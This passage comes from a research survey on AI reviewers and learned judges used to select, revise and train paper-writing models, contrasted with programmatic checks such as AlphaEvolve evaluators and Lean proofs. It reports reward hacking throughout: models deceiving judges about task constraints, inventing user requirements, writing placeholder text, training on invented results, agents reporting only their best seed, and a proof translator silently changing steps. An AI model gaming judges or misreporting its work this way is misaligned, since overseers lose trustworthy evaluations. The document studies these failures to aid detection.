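If the "best" revision was the one Stanford Reviewer scored highest, part of the 0.65 is luck too. If it was chosen by the guiding reviewer's score, Stanford Reviewer's random errors did not affect the choice, so the 0.65 is not inflated by selection. The ratio of 0.65 to 1.16 also doesn't give the share of the improvement that is real, because the two judges may use their scales differently. Stanford Reviewer gave exactly 5.2 to six of the ten originals with published scores, so it may not distinguish finely between papers.

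The judges don't agree about which of those ten papers improved most. The correlation between the gains in their scores is about −0.01, although with ten papers the true value could be anywhere from about −0.6 to 0.6. The paper that gained most from the guiding reviewer, three points, gained 0.6 from Stanford Reviewer. Two papers lost points with Stanford Reviewer, and one stayed level. The papers could still have genuinely improved, if they all improved by a similar amount and the differences between gains are mostly noise. The result is equally compatible with both judges sharing a general preference for papers that have been through this process.

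*How Can Rhetoric Reward-Hack AI Reviewers?* (2026) reports that even when rewriting papers moves different reviewers' average scores in the same direction, the reviewers agree only weakly on which papers' scores changed most.

Yang and Wang (2026), in *Ranking Agreement Does Not Reveal Paragraph-Edit Agreement*, tested this with much smaller changes. They used two models that other researchers had trained to predict whether a conference would accept a paper. Both have three billion parameters and come from the same base model, but they were trained on different collections of papers. A newer model wrote several thousand single-paragraph revisions of 198 ICLR papers, and automated checks removed any revisions that changed a fact or the strength of a claim.

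The predictors' rankings of the original papers had a correlation of 0.603, but their rankings of different edits to the same paper, by change in score, had an average correlation of only 0.047. Yang and Wang also tried choosing the best of five edits to each paper. This gained one to two points out of 100 when the same predictor chose and scored the edit. When the other predictor chose, the edit scored no better than a random one.

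These edits had tiny effects. A typical rewrite moved the scores only about twice as much as adding a single space somewhere in the paper. The predictors did agree somewhat, at 0.226, about which scrambled paragraphs did the most damage, so an insensitive measure doesn't fully explain the low correlation. The result may not carry over to larger reviewers or larger revisions. Even so, Yang and Wang cite another 2026 experiment with whole-paper revisions, in which reviewers' scores correlated at 0.804 for the original papers but only at 0.085 to 0.415 for the gains from revision.

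Developers therefore can't assume that a judge validated on finished papers will pick good edits. If a loop keeps every paragraph that one judge scores slightly higher, it may mostly be fitting the paper to that judge's quirks. This also gives some support to *AppliedScientist*. If small changes in wording rarely raise two judges' scores at once, a gain under both could be a sign that something more substantial changed.

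But larger changes to presentation alone can also raise the scores of reviewers that gave no feedback, as Yang and Wang note from other experiments. Yang, Sha and colleagues (2026) found in *No Hidden Prompts Needed!* that rewrites which left the evidence unchanged raised scores by an average of 1.21 points out of 10 across Claude Sonnet 4, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-5-mini. The guiding reviewer in *AppliedScientist* raised its scores by about as much after new experiments. The two figures aren't directly comparable because the papers and reviewers differ, but the size of a gain is clearly a poor guide to whether evidence or presentation caused it.

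A paper may not need real evidence to convince a language-model reviewer. In *BadScientist*, Jiang, Feng and colleagues (2025) had o3, o4-mini and GPT-4.1 together score fabricated papers. The papers received acceptance-level scores in up to 67% of cases when the threshold was matched to a conference's acceptance rate, and in up to 82% at a looser threshold. These reviewer models are now old, and newer ones may be harder to mislead.

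In *AppliedScientist*, the new experiments are better evidence of real improvement than the second judge's scores. An agent that reruns a comparison against a stronger baseline has probably improved the paper, regardless of the score either reviewer gives it. A reader could check this in the code and logs.

### Criticisms that disappear and papers that stay rejected

Li, Gu and colleagues (2025), in *LLM-REVal*, checked by hand whether revisions had dealt with the criticisms that reviewers stopped making. They simulated several rounds of submission with 100 human-written ICLR papers and a set of machine-written papers on the same topics. The machine-written papers contained results predicted by a model rather than measured. GPT-5.5 was the main reviewer, with DeepSeek-V4-Pro and Gemini 3.1 Pro for comparison. Papers that scored below 6 went back for revision, for up to six rounds in all.

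After one revision, the average score from GPT-5.5 rose from 4.99 to 5.29 for the human-written papers and from 5.37 to 5.80 for the machine-written ones. The other two reviewers also gave higher scores after revision. Part of the increase is probably regression to the mean, since papers chosen for their low scores tend to score higher at the next review even if nobody changes them.

Li and colleagues then compared reviews of 22 papers before and after revision and found 230 criticisms that appeared only in the reviews of the originals. Rewriting could not have resolved 56 of these, such as requests for a new baseline. Annotators examined the other 174 and found that the revisions had addressed 81, or only about a third of the 230. The rest may have disappeared because reviews vary, as they do even after harmless edits.

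Li and colleagues treat the 81 addressed criticisms as consistent with the higher scores, which is reasonable because rewriting fixed many real problems. But a system that counts a weakness as resolved when the next review omits it will overstate its progress. If any of the 128 resolved weaknesses in *AppliedScientist* were counted this way, the true number is lower.

Revision did not raise some papers' scores. Most of the human-written papers that still scored low after the last round were about the limitations or risks of models, such as failures, bias and misuse. GPT-5.5 gave these papers an average score of 5.00 before revision and 4.75 after five revisions. Human reviewers had given them average scores between 4.5 and 6.5, and ICLR had accepted several.

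Papers chosen because their scores stayed low will naturally show little change in score, so a second comparison is more persuasive. Li and colleagues paired each paper about limitations with a paper that proposed a new method and had the same human score. On average, the three AI reviewers scored the papers about limitations 0.31 to 0.48 points lower.

This preference matters more in a loop than in a single review. The AI Scientist's one successful workshop paper reported that its idea didn't work. A pipeline that revises until the score reaches 6 might abandon such a paper or describe the failure more positively. Li and colleagues found a correlation that suggests more positive wording could raise the score. Human-written papers with more negative words in the abstract tended to score lower, but among machine-written papers, whose abstracts kept a positive tone however many such words they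 contained, the scores tended to be higher.

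## Training a model on a reviewer's score

Unlike selection and revision, training changes the model that writes the papers, so its effects last after the developer switches the reviewer off.

### How a score becomes an update

A language model writes one token (a word or part of a word) at a time, and its weights determine how likely each possible next token is. Each training step makes the tokens in high-scoring outputs slightly more likely and those in low-scoring outputs slightly less likely.

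One common method is group relative policy optimization (GRPO). The model writes a group of outputs for the same prompt, often eight, and the algorithm compares each score *rᵢ* with the rest of the group:

Aᵢ = (rᵢ − mean of the group) / (standard deviation of the group)

Training makes outputs with a positive *A* more likely. Four drafts that score 4, 5, 5 and 6 get *A* values of about −1.4, 0, 0 and 1.4. Four drafts that score 5.0, 5.1, 5.1 and 5.2 get the same values, because the formula divides by the spread. If the drafts on a topic are about equally good, a small difference in score caused by phrasing can affect the weights as much as a large difference in quality would.

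Training can also produce papers that selection would almost never find. Suppose a reviewer gives extra credit for five habits of style, each of which appears independently in one draft in ten. All five appear together in one draft in 100,000, so a developer choosing among 100 drafts has about a 0.1% chance of getting one. Training can reward each habit separately, and once each appears in nine drafts out of ten, 59% of drafts contain all five. This helps explain why reinforcement learning moved Gao and colleagues' models much further from their starting point than best-of-*n* did. Training is also done only once, whereas best-of-100 requires 100 drafts for every paper.

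### CycleResearcher and its loss function

In an early attempt, *CycleResearcher* (Weng, Zhu and colleagues, 2024) trained a paper-writing model of the same name on scores from its companion reviewer, CycleReviewer.

The reviewer is Mistral-Large-2, an open model with 123 billion parameters, trained on the reviews of 4,189 papers from ICLR 2024. It writes several reviews of each paper, from the harshest to the most favourable, and the average of their overall scores is the reward. On other ICLR papers, its verdict was right 74% of the time, compared with 75% for an individual human reviewer. Its scores were also closer to the average of the other reviewers' scores than one person's were, with a typical error of 0.92 points compared with 1.16. That is a reduction of 21%, although the abstract gives 26.89%. Part of this advantage comes from averaging several simulated scores, because a single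 human score is noisier.

The team first trained the writer to imitate 12,696 papers accepted at leading conferences. It then used the reference lists of 4,152 recent papers as topics. The writer produced three papers for each list, CycleReviewer scored them, and the highest- and lowest-scoring papers formed a preference pair. The team trained the writer on these pairs and repeated the process with the updated model, using a third of the data in each round.

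The training minimizes a loss, a number that gets smaller as the model moves in the desired direction. It combines a method called Simple Preference Optimization (SimPO) with an extra term:

L = −E[ log σ( (β/|y_w|) · log π(y_w | x) − (β/|y_l|) · log π(y_l | x) − γ ) ] − λ · E[ log π(y_w | x) ]

- *x* is the reference list, *y_w* the winning paper and *y_l* the losing one. *E* is an average over all the pairs.
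- *π(y | x)* is the probability that the model would write paper *y* from list *x*. Dividing its logarithm by the paper's length in tokens, |*y*|, keeps a long paper from looking unlikely just because it is long.
- *β* sets how much a difference between the two papers counts, and *γ* is the margin by which the winner should lead.
- *σ* is the logistic function, which turns any number into one between 0 and 1. Its negative logarithm is close to zero when the winner leads by much more than *γ*, and large when the loser leads.
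- *λ* sets the weight of the extra term, which rewards the model for making the winning paper itself more likely.

Without the extra term, the loss depends only on the gap between the two papers' probabilities. The model can then reduce the loss by making both papers less likely, as long as the lower-scored paper's probability falls faster. When Weng and colleagues removed the term, the writing model produced repetitive text and serious errors, and its acceptance rate under CycleReviewer fell from 35% to 12%.

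The formula does not include the scores themselves, so a pair that scored 7 and 3 counts the same as one that scored 5.3 and 5.2, even if the second difference is noise. Close scores are likely when one model writes three papers from the same references, and Landesberg's results suggest that judges perform worst when comparing such similar candidates.

### Rewards for results that nobody measured

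To save time, Weng and colleagues had the writer invent its experimental results during training. It wrote three papers for each of 4,152 lists, or 12,456 in total. At the speed and price that Lu and colleagues reported for The AI Scientist in 2024, real experiments for that many papers would have taken about four months on one eight-GPU machine and cost $125,000 to $187,000.

All the results were invented, so the reward could not depend on whether they were true. A winning paper might have had a more sensible experimental design than the losing one, or just more believable numbers, and the training would have reinforced either. The team intended the writer to plan research that people or other systems would carry out. They include one example in which a coding model ran the planned experiments in six hours for about $20 and CycleResearcher wrote up the real results. But the preference training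 did not reward the writer for reporting real results accurately.

CycleReviewer's scores for the finished papers, out of 10, were as follows:

| Papers | Average score | Share that CycleReviewer accepted |
|---|---|---|
| Human papers that conferences had accepted | 5.69 | Not reported |
| CycleResearcher, 12 billion parameters | 5.36 | 35.1% |
| Human preprints | 5.24 | 29.6% |
| The same CycleResearcher before preference training | 5.12 | 29.8% |
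| The AI Scientist | 4.31 | 0% |

A version with 72 billion parameters scored 5.38, but the largest, with 123 billion, scored 5.15. Weng and colleagues describe the quality as close to that of human preprints. However, the 12-billion-parameter model scored below the preprints before preference training and above them afterward. That training used scores from the same reviewer that made the comparison, and the people who wrote the preprints did not have those scores to work from.

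Human readers scored CycleResearcher's papers lower. Three experts in language processing each rated ten of its papers and ten from The AI Scientist under ICLR's guidelines, giving averages of 4.8 and 3.6. In 2024, ICLR's own reviewers gave all submissions an average of 5.5 and accepted papers an average of 6.4.

Each CycleResearcher paper that the experts read was the best of 100 by CycleReviewer's score. In the team's tests, this kind of selection raised the average score from 5.36 to 7.02. CycleReviewer therefore scored such papers 1.3 points above accepted conference papers, while the experts rated them 1.6 points below. There were only three experts, and they may have been stricter than ICLR's reviewers, but they would have to be much stricter to account for the whole 1.6-point gap.

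Most of this inflation probably came from selection, which added 1.66 points to the score, compared with 0.24 for the preference training. A few rounds of training on pairs drawn from three papers applied much less optimization pressure than best-of-100 selection. The experts did not rate papers from before the training or papers picked at random, so their ratings can't show whether the training helped or hurt.

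### A second judge with the same background

In an appendix, Weng and colleagues tested whether the writer had merely learned to exploit CycleReviewer. They trained a second reviewer and compared the two reviewers' scores for CycleResearcher's papers:

| Reviewer | Average lowest score | Average highest score | Average score | Acceptance rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CycleReviewer | 3.52 | 6.72 | 5.36 | 31.07% |
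| Second reviewer | 3.38 | 6.65 | 5.29 | 28.65% |

The accompanying text gives the difference in average score as 0.14, but the table shows 0.07. The 0.14 is the gap between the average lowest scores. The acceptance rate of 31.07% also conflicts with the 35.13% in the main results, and the lowest and highest scores differ slightly from those results, so the table may describe another batch of papers.

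Weng and colleagues conclude that the writer has learned genuine research capabilities, but their check shows only that it is unlikely to have heavily exploited quirks in CycleReviewer's training examples. If it had, the second reviewer, which they trained on the test portion of the same ICLR 2024 review data, would probably have scored its papers much lower. Both reviewers started from the same Mistral model and learned from ICLR reviews, so the writer could have raised both scores by appealing to a preference they inherited from that model or from ICLR's reviewers. Neither reviewer could detect that the results were invented.

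The second reviewer also did not score papers from before the preference training, so we can't tell whether the improvement carries over. Its score of 5.29 for the later papers would be an improvement of 0.17 if it had given the earlier ones 5.12, as CycleReviewer did, but no improvement if it had given them 5.29 too. Weng and colleagues acknowledge as a limitation that the writer might learn "superficial aspects of writing" that the reviewer overvalues, and propose updating both models together.

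### Grading research plans against an answer key

A rubric, or list of specific requirements, can make a reward depend less on general impressions. In *Training AI Co-Scientists Using Rubric Rewards* (2025), Goel, Hazra and colleagues used this approach at Meta to train a model that writes research plans of up to 750 words.

A language model extracted a research goal, a rubric and a reference solution from each of 6,872 published machine-learning papers, and another model cut each rubric to ten items. One goal was to improve the documentation that language models read before using software tools. Its rubric required a fully automated method, as the goal stated, and also a way to decide when to stop revising, which the goal left out. The model being trained, a 30-billion-parameter Qwen model, received only the goal and wrote a plan. A frozen copy of the same model graded the plan using the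 goal, the rubric and the reference solution. The copy can grade usefully because checking a plan against them is easier than writing the plan.

The reward was the share of rubric items that the plan satisfied, minus a penalty if it broke the length or format rules. An item counted only if the grader found that the relevant part of the plan violated none of seven general guidelines, such as giving good reasons and avoiding needless cost. Plans grew much longer in early runs, and a longer plan is more likely to touch on every item, so a length limit was necessary.

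Twenty-five experts compared plans from the original and trained models for 100 goals. Three experts judged each pair and had 45 minutes per judgement, for a total of 225 hours.

| Criterion | Judgements that favoured the trained model |
|---|---|
| Addresses the requirements | 77.1% |
| Likely to lead to better results | 73.4% |
| Soundness | 72.5% |
| Overall score | 70.0% |
| Clear to carry out | 43.7% |
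| Feasible, without needless complexity | 36.4% |

The average overall score rose from 7.31 to 7.89 out of 10. When all three experts agreed, they favoured the trained model 31 times and the original twice. This is good evidence that training on a learned judge's score can produce work that experts rate more highly. However, the experts did not carry out the plans. The plans also contained no results, so the comparison could not test whether this training makes a model more likely to invent them.

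The training also showed signs of over-optimization. The grader's scores kept rising, but after about step 120 they began to diverge from those of Claude 4 Sonnet, a stronger held-out judge. Later plans contained more superfluous detail, which Goel and colleagues suspect misled the grader. They used the model from step 100 in the expert study, so the study's 70% result comes from a model trained only up to a point before the divergence.

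Even then, the grader was unreliable on one criterion. It scored the plans as increasingly efficient in cost and effort, while Claude, the held-out judge, scored them as less efficient. The experts' low ratings for feasibility support Claude's scores.

Claude 4 Sonnet was less reliable about individual plans. When it judged which of two plans was better overall, it agreed with the majority of the experts only 50% of the time, compared with 75% for GPT-5. Averages over many plans can still reveal a trend that is not visible in single judgements, but step 120 is only a rough estimate of when the plans stopped improving. Goel and colleagues point out that a developer training a frontier model would have no stronger model to use as a check and would need human experts throughout.

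### When the score and the stronger judge both rise

A held-out judge can also fail to give a warning. Liu, Yu and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training*, using general instructions such as requests for short essays, not research papers.

The team treated OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b, a fairly strong model, as a "gold-standard" judge, much as Gao and colleagues had done with a large reward model. It scored about 164,000 answers from 0 to 9, and the team trained smaller Qwen judges to reproduce those scores. Some of the small judges gave a score immediately, and others wrote out their reasoning first. The team then used each judge to train three small language models for up to 1,200 steps with batches of 1,024, so the judge scored more than a million answers in a full run.

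With the judges that scored immediately, the familiar pattern appeared. Most of the trained models eventually received the maximum score of 9 from the judge that trained them, while their gold-standard scores rose at first and then fell. Larger judges delayed the fall and raised the peak but did not prevent the fall. A penalty for moving away from the original model, at four different strengths, did not prevent it either. (In Goel and colleagues' tests with a smaller plan writer, removing this penalty improved the plans.)

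Training with judges that reasoned before scoring raised the models' gold-standard scores, slowly for 700 to 1,000 steps and then quickly, but at least one model earned high scores through deception. The researchers read 100 answers from this model, which they had built from Llama 3.1 8B, and found the same deception throughout. Instead of doing what the user had asked, the model wrote text that misled the judge about what the task allowed and vouched for its own answer. The gold-standard judge gave such answers high marks, even though it already had instructions to look for answers designed to win a high score. Adding warnings about this specific trick did not help.

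Standard validation would not have predicted which judges led to which result:

| Judge used in training | Agreement with the gold-standard judge (100 = perfect) | Final gold-standard scores of the trained models |
|---|---|---|
| 14B, scores immediately | 87.8 | Low |
| 14B, scores immediately with a rubric | 89.7 | Low |
| 8B, reasons first, learned from scores only | 86.0 | Low |
| 4B, reasons first, learned from the gold-standard judge's reasoning | 85.9 | High, through deception |
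| 8B, reasons first, learned from the gold-standard judge's reasoning | 89.3 | High, through deception |

All five judges agreed closely with the gold standard on ordinary answers, but training then produced answers unlike any in the validation set. The gold-standard judge had written a rubric for each task for the judge with the highest agreement. Training on that judge's scores still led to low gold-standard scores.

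Liu and colleagues describe the judges in the last two rows as more effective because they led to higher gold-standard scores. The trained models earned those scores through deception, so the table also shows when an exploit transfers from one judge to another. A small judge that had learned to copy the gold-standard judge's reasoning probably shared more of its weaknesses, so exploits that worked on the small judge also worked on the gold-standard judge. When the small judges learned only from the scores, the trained models found exploits that the gold-standard judge did not reward.

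The deception also worked on a judge that was not used in training. Arena-Hard is a public benchmark on which a language model compares each answer with one from a baseline model. With GPT-4.1 as the judge, the deceptive Llama model scored 89.6% on creative writing, ahead of Gemini 2.5 at 85.2%, but only 39.1% on difficult technical prompts. Another Llama model, trained by a judge that compared answers in pairs, scored 90.8% on creative writing and 86.2% on the technical prompts, close to OpenAI's o3. It had learned to invent user requirements that its own answer met, and GPT-4.1 tended to treat them as genuine.

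GPT-4.1 and gpt-oss-120b both come from OpenAI, and the team reported no benchmark results with another company's judge. The exploit might have transferred less well to such a judge. Transfer also isn't guaranteed, as Yang and Wang found with single-paragraph edits. Those edits had tiny effects, while the Llama models had over a thousand steps to find a strategy with a large effect.

A drop in a held-out judge's scores is therefore more informative than a rise. If the held-out judge's scores fall while the training judge's rise, the model is very likely exploiting the training judge. If both rise, the model may have improved, or it may have found an exploit that works on both judges, and here only reading the answers showed which had happened.

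The trick would hardly work for a research paper, because an editor would immediately notice that there was no paper. A model trained on paper scores would have to raise them in subtler ways, such as describing an untuned baseline in a way that reviewers tend to accept. A person who read 100 such papers might not notice anything wrong.

### What later systems train

Apart from CycleResearcher, the reinforcement-learning systems covered in *Can AI Be a Good Peer Reviewer?* train reviewers rather than paper writers. One reason may be that reporting real results requires a new set of experiments for every paper a writer produces during training.

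Recent work has also used human scores and decisions to train the reviewer. *ProReviewer* (2026) rewards a reviewer for matching human scores, and in the second phase of training it gives twice as much weight to another language model's assessment of the review. If a developer used such a reviewer to train a writer, the writer could inherit the errors of both models.

A rising reward doesn't always mean that a model's verdicts are improving, even when the target is a known conference decision. *PaperScorer* (2026) trained two small models to predict acceptance at ICLR and gave every correctly formatted prediction at least 0.2 points. The reward rose as the models learned the format, but their balance of accept and reject verdicts barely changed. They were too willing to accept papers at the start and became slightly more so.

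Other developers train models to propose ideas, which take far fewer resources to produce than papers. In *Debate as Reward* (2026), a language model judged whether a generated idea matched the abstract of a real paper. The developers found many forms of reward hacking, in which a model raises its reward without doing the task better. In one, the model wrote incomplete placeholder phrases. The judge had the real abstract and may have used it to fill in the gaps. The developers responded by rewriting the judge's instructions and having several agents debate each verdict.

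*TIGER* (2026) trains a model to propose ideas that suit a particular researcher's taste, and tries to avoid rewarding persuasive wording. Before the reward model scores an idea, a separate frozen model rewrites it in neutral language while keeping its scientific content. Another judge subtracts points if the idea repeats existing work, would have little value even if it succeeded, or has a method that doesn't fit its question.

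A developer could do the same with papers, which should reduce the reward for a confident abstract. It would not help with an untuned baseline or an invented result, because the neutral version would contain the same comparison and the same numbers.

Replacing the reviewer with measured results removes the reward for wording, but training can still narrow what a model proposes. In *Towards Execution-Grounded Automated AI Research* (2026), a model proposed ideas for machine-learning experiments and received a reward based on how well they worked when run. The average reward rose during training, but the model converged on two ideas and the best result in each round did not clearly improve.

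## How a learned judge differs from a program that measures results

Suppose a paper claims that a new training method cuts an image classifier's test error from 10.0% to 9.7%. A pipeline could check the claim with a program that runs the old and new classifiers on hidden data, or with a language model that reads the paper.

The program feeds the two trained classifiers 10,000 images whose labels the pipeline never had, and counts the mistakes. It finds 1,000 for the old method and 970 for the new one, so the paper's numbers are right. But the program uses only predictions and labels, so it would return the same counts if the developers had tuned only the new method, or if somebody had published that method years ago. If the training data had contained copies of the hidden images, the program would report fewer mistakes without any warning.

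An accurate count can still fail to support the claim. Suppose the old classifier mislabels 215 images that the new one gets right, and the new one mislabels 185 that the old one gets right. If the methods were equally good, the gap between those two numbers would have a standard deviation of about 20 (the square root of their total, 400), and chance would produce a gap of 30 or more about one time in seven. This calculation covers only the chance involved in choosing the images. Retraining both classifiers from different random starting points would also change the counts.

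The judge works from the paper's text and what it learned about the field in training. It can object that the old method used for comparison is out of date, that 3% here means 0.3 percentage points, or that the table has no error bars. However, it has no access to the 10,000 predictions, so it can't tell whether the 9.7% was measured or invented.

A learned judge can also misread what is on the page. The AI Scientist's showcase paper from 2024 described a rise in error from 0.090 to 0.093 as a 3.3% improvement. A program that subtracts one number from the other always gets the direction right, but a reader may accept the word "improvement". When Dycke and Gurevych altered results in papers without changing the conclusions, none of their twelve automated reviewers reacted measurably to the contradiction.

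| | Program that runs the classifiers | Judge that reads the paper |
|---|---|---|
| Input | Predictions and hidden labels | Text, tables and figures |
| Repeatability | Same count for the same predictions, but a new count after retraining | Score can change from call to call on the same paper |
| Coverage | One quantity on one dataset | Anything the paper discusses, including novelty and importance |
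| Cost | Computing time, plus the work of writing the test | A few model calls |
| Inspection | Anyone can read the code and recount | The written reasons may not be what produced the score |
| Repair | Correct the faulty line and rescore every candidate | Change the instructions or retrain, then validate again |

Costs vary a good deal. Akhbari describes Glia, which designs scheduling rules for AI servers and scores them in a simulator, as using no more than 15 simulator runs and about $30 per design. Training a large model to test one idea can cost many thousands of times more. Programs have the clearest advantage in repair, because developers can correct a faulty line of code, whereas the code-quality judge that improved only slightly over six revisions had no faulty line to correct.

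### Omissions and lucky runs

A program that measures results fails where its specification leaves something out. Zhang and colleagues cite ScienceAgentBench, a set of 102 data-analysis tasks, on which one Claude configuration wrote code that ran 92.2% of the time but completed the task only 32.4% of the time. A program that checked only whether the code ran would have passed almost three times as many answers as it should have.

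One easy way to find an omission is to remove something the task is supposed to need. In DiscoveryBench, models draw a hypothesis from data and are scored by comparing it with a reference answer. Zhang and colleagues report that Llama 3 scored 12.1 with the data and 11.5 without it. Most of the first score therefore came from the question and its accompanying description, which nobody could have known from that score alone.

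Like a program that measures results, a learned judge can miss things because its review form omits them. It can also misread the work it is scoring, which a program mostly doesn't do.

Learned judges and programs that measure results both become less reliable when a system picks the luckiest of many noisy runs. Suppose a classifier's error varies between training runs with a standard deviation of 0.2 percentage points. The best of 20 runs will, on average, have an error 0.37 points below the method's true error. A new method no better than the old one would then appear to cut the error from 10.0% to about 9.6%.

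The Automated Alignment Researcher (AAR) is a group of agents that search for ways to train a strong model under a weaker one's supervision. Akhbari writes that some of them privately ran a method with many random seeds and shared only the best result. Human baselines can involve selection too. Zhang and colleagues note that the 32-hour human score on RE-Bench, a test of research engineering, is the best of four separate eight-hour attempts.

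The usual protection is to keep some data out of the search. AIRA₂, a pipeline for machine-learning tasks, divides each task's data into three parts. Its agents train on one part, the search selects programs by their scores on another, and the third stays hidden until the run ends. Scoring a program on the hidden data removes most of the luck from its score. A fresh review from a judge also removes luck, but it doesn't remove any bias that all the judge's reviews share.

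### AlphaEvolve and the AI co-scientist

Google's AlphaEvolve and AI co-scientist use similar loops but very different evaluators. Each system keeps a population of candidates, uses Gemini models to alter the better ones, scores the results and repeats. AlphaEvolve evolves computer programs and scores them with code, while the AI co-scientist evolves hypotheses written in words and uses language models to rank them.

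An AlphaEvolve user supplies a description of the problem, a simple starting program and, usually, the evaluator, which *Mathematical exploration and discovery at scale* (2025) calls the "fitness function". At each step, the system picks a high-scoring program from its database and shows it to a language model along with other good examples. A cheaper Gemini model makes most of the proposals, and a stronger one occasionally contributes better ones. The model edits only the region that the user has marked, and the evaluator runs the new program. A quick test removes weak candidates before a more demanding one. The database keeps some programs because they are different, so that the population doesn't converge on one approach.

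*AlphaEvolve* (Novikov, Vũ and colleagues, 2025) introduced the system of the same name. Its best-known result is a procedure for multiplying two 4×4 matrices of complex numbers with 48 multiplications, where applying Strassen's 1969 method twice takes 49. Anyone can check the procedure by expanding the algebra and comparing it with the ordinary product, so there is practically no gap between passing the check and being correct. On a set of more than 50 mathematical problems, AlphaEvolve matched the best known result in about 75% of cases and improved on it in about 20%. It also found a rule for assigning jobs to machines in Google's data centres, which recovers an average of 0.7% of the company's computing resources. A simulator guided that search and could have differed from a real data centre, so the measurement after deployment is stronger evidence.

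Writing a good evaluator can take most of the effort. *Intentmaking and Sensemaking* (2026), a study of experts who used AlphaEvolve, found that they spent many months discovering the hidden constraints that would steer it towards valid solutions. They often learned what they had failed to specify only when AlphaEvolve returned a result that satisfied the evaluator but wasn't what they wanted.

Gottweis, Weng and colleagues described the other system in *Towards an AI co-scientist* (2025). A scientist enters a research goal. One agent searches the literature and writes hypotheses, another reviews them, and a third runs a tournament in which a model compares two hypotheses at a time, sometimes after a simulated debate. Other agents combine or refine the leading hypotheses and summarize recurring criticisms for the next round.

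The tournament uses Elo ratings, which come from chess. In the standard version, a hypothesis A with rating R_A should beat B with probability

E_A = 1 / (1 + 10^((R_B − R_A)/400))

and after the match its rating becomes

R_A + K(S_A − E_A)

where S_A is 1 for a win and 0 for a loss, and K sets how far one match can move the rating. A lead of 200 points means an expected win rate of 76%.

These ratings are relative. A tournament among fifty wrong hypotheses still produces a winner, and that winner's rating may be as high as that of a correct hypothesis in another tournament. AlphaEvolve's count of 48 multiplications, by contrast, doesn't depend on what else is in the database. Gottweis and colleagues checked the ratings on difficult multiple-choice science questions and found that higher-rated answers were more often correct. This is useful evidence, but those questions had known answers,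 unlike a new hypothesis.

The laboratory results are a better test because they don't depend on how well a hypothesis is written. The system suggested existing drugs that might treat acute myeloid leukaemia, and several of those the team tested inhibited leukaemia cells in the laboratory. It also proposed targets for treating liver scarring, and drugs aimed at some of them reduced signs of scarring in small lab-grown liver tissues. In a third project, it proposed that certain genetic elements spread between species of bacteria by using the tails of different viruses. A laboratory had already confirmed that mechanism but had not yet published the finding.

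These successes show that the system can propose hypotheses worth testing. They are much weaker evidence that the tournament ranks hypotheses well, because experts helped choose what went to the laboratory and the team did not test a comparison group of low-ranked hypotheses. If low-ranked drugs had worked just as often, the successes would be due to the models that write the hypotheses, not to the ranking. A direct test would give the laboratory equal numbers of high-ranked and randomly chosen suggestions without revealing which were which. Such a test would be expensive, and the expense of laboratory work is also why the system uses a tournament to rank hypotheses.

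Measured results can differ sharply from judgements of ideas. In MLRC-Bench, agents proposed and implemented methods for seven machine-learning research competitions. Zhang and colleagues report a correlation of −0.06 between the methods' rated novelty and their measured effectiveness, so a pipeline that selected for apparent novelty would not have got better-performing methods. As they point out, the novelty ratings could still be right, since a new method can easily be a bad one.

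### Proofs that a computer can check

Mathematics has the strictest programmatic check. A formal proof spells out every step down to the basic rules of logic, so software can verify all of them. Thomas Hales explains the practice in *What mathematicians should know about the Lean Theorem Prover* (2026). Lean, the most popular such software among mathematicians, has a central checker called the kernel, which accepts or rejects a proof regardless of how well it is explained.

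This check used to take so much work that people did it for only a few famous theorems. The formal proof of the Kepler conjecture, about the densest way to pack spheres, took about 20 work-years and 500,000 lines. In 2026, Anthropic's AI agents wrote a 13-million-line formal proof of Fermat's Last Theorem in 11 days.

OpenAI tried the approach on a much larger scale on October 6, 2026, when it posted 722 manuscripts by an unreleased model on 372 mathematical problems. The next day it withdrew three of them because of a sign error, according to Retraction Watch's *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts* (2026). The error invalidated the argument in one manuscript and a construction that the other two relied on.

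Xena's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026), a post on a blog for mathematicians who use the software, reports that none of the three had been checked in Lean and that around 45% of the manuscripts include some Lean code. OpenAI had warned that "some of the unformalized results could have issues", in a notice quoted in *OpenAI Math Collection* (2026), a catalogue of the computer-science results.

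The withdrawals are weak evidence that checking works. The three count as only one error, because two followed from the first. About 55% of the manuscripts had no Lean code, so a single error placed at random would more likely than not have fallen in an unchecked one. The better reason to trust the checked results is that an argument depending on a wrong sign cannot pass the kernel, so whoever is formalizing it has to repair the step or find another route.

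### What the checker leaves open

A proof checker establishes that a proof is valid for the statement in the code, which may not be the statement in the paper. Xena gives a two-line Lean version of Fermat's Last Theorem that looks right but is false. The theorem says that aⁿ + bⁿ never equals cⁿ for positive whole numbers a, b and c when n is at least 3. The Lean version is false because it uses Lean's natural numbers, which include zero, and 0³ + 0³ = 0³.

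A mistake that makes a statement false is harmless, because Lean will reject any attempt to prove it. A mistake that makes the statement easier to prove is more dangerous. If a theorem covers all objects with some property, and a slip in the definition means that no object has that property, the theorem is true only because it applies to nothing, and Lean will accept the proof.

A mismatch between a formal statement and the intended theorem is easier to rule out for some results than for others. One of OpenAI's manuscripts proves that the zeta function, which governs how prime numbers are distributed, has no zeros with real part above 7/8. *On mass-produced math* (Leech, Fraser and Grietzer, 2026) points out that the formal statement takes nine lines and uses the standard library's definition of the function, which leaves little room for a mismatch. The formal statement of the classification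 of finite simple groups is much harder to inspect. The company Axiom has a checked proof, but the definitions behind its statement fill about 5,600 lines, and the Xena post's author had not met anyone who claimed to have checked all the important ones. The author considers the proof's existence the strongest evidence that the definitions are right. That makes sense, because a wrongly defined group would probably make the classification false and therefore impossible to prove.

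For some manuscripts, the code and the paper plainly make different claims. Of 290 OpenAI results with Lean code, around 38 have code that doesn't state the paper's main theorem. One paper claims to settle Lech's multiplicity conjecture, a question in algebra open since 1960, but its headline Lean theorem is the paper's Corollary 5.4, and OpenAI never said otherwise. A pipeline that gave credit for the presence of Lean code would have passed all 290. Nobody had confirmed that the formal statements matched the original problems when Leech and colleagues wrote, four days after the release. In November, Xena still described these checks as incomplete for many papers but saw no reason to expect failures.

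The written proof can also differ from the formal one. Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen (2026), in *Navier–Stokes Lost in Translation*, argue that OpenAI's Lean proof about the equations of fluid flow does not match its written proof. An AI translator whose only goal is code that Lean accepts can repair or replace a step without reporting the change. The theorem is still true if its formal statement is faithful, but Lean's check then doesn't verify the argument that people will read and build on. This matters if the paper is what gets scored.

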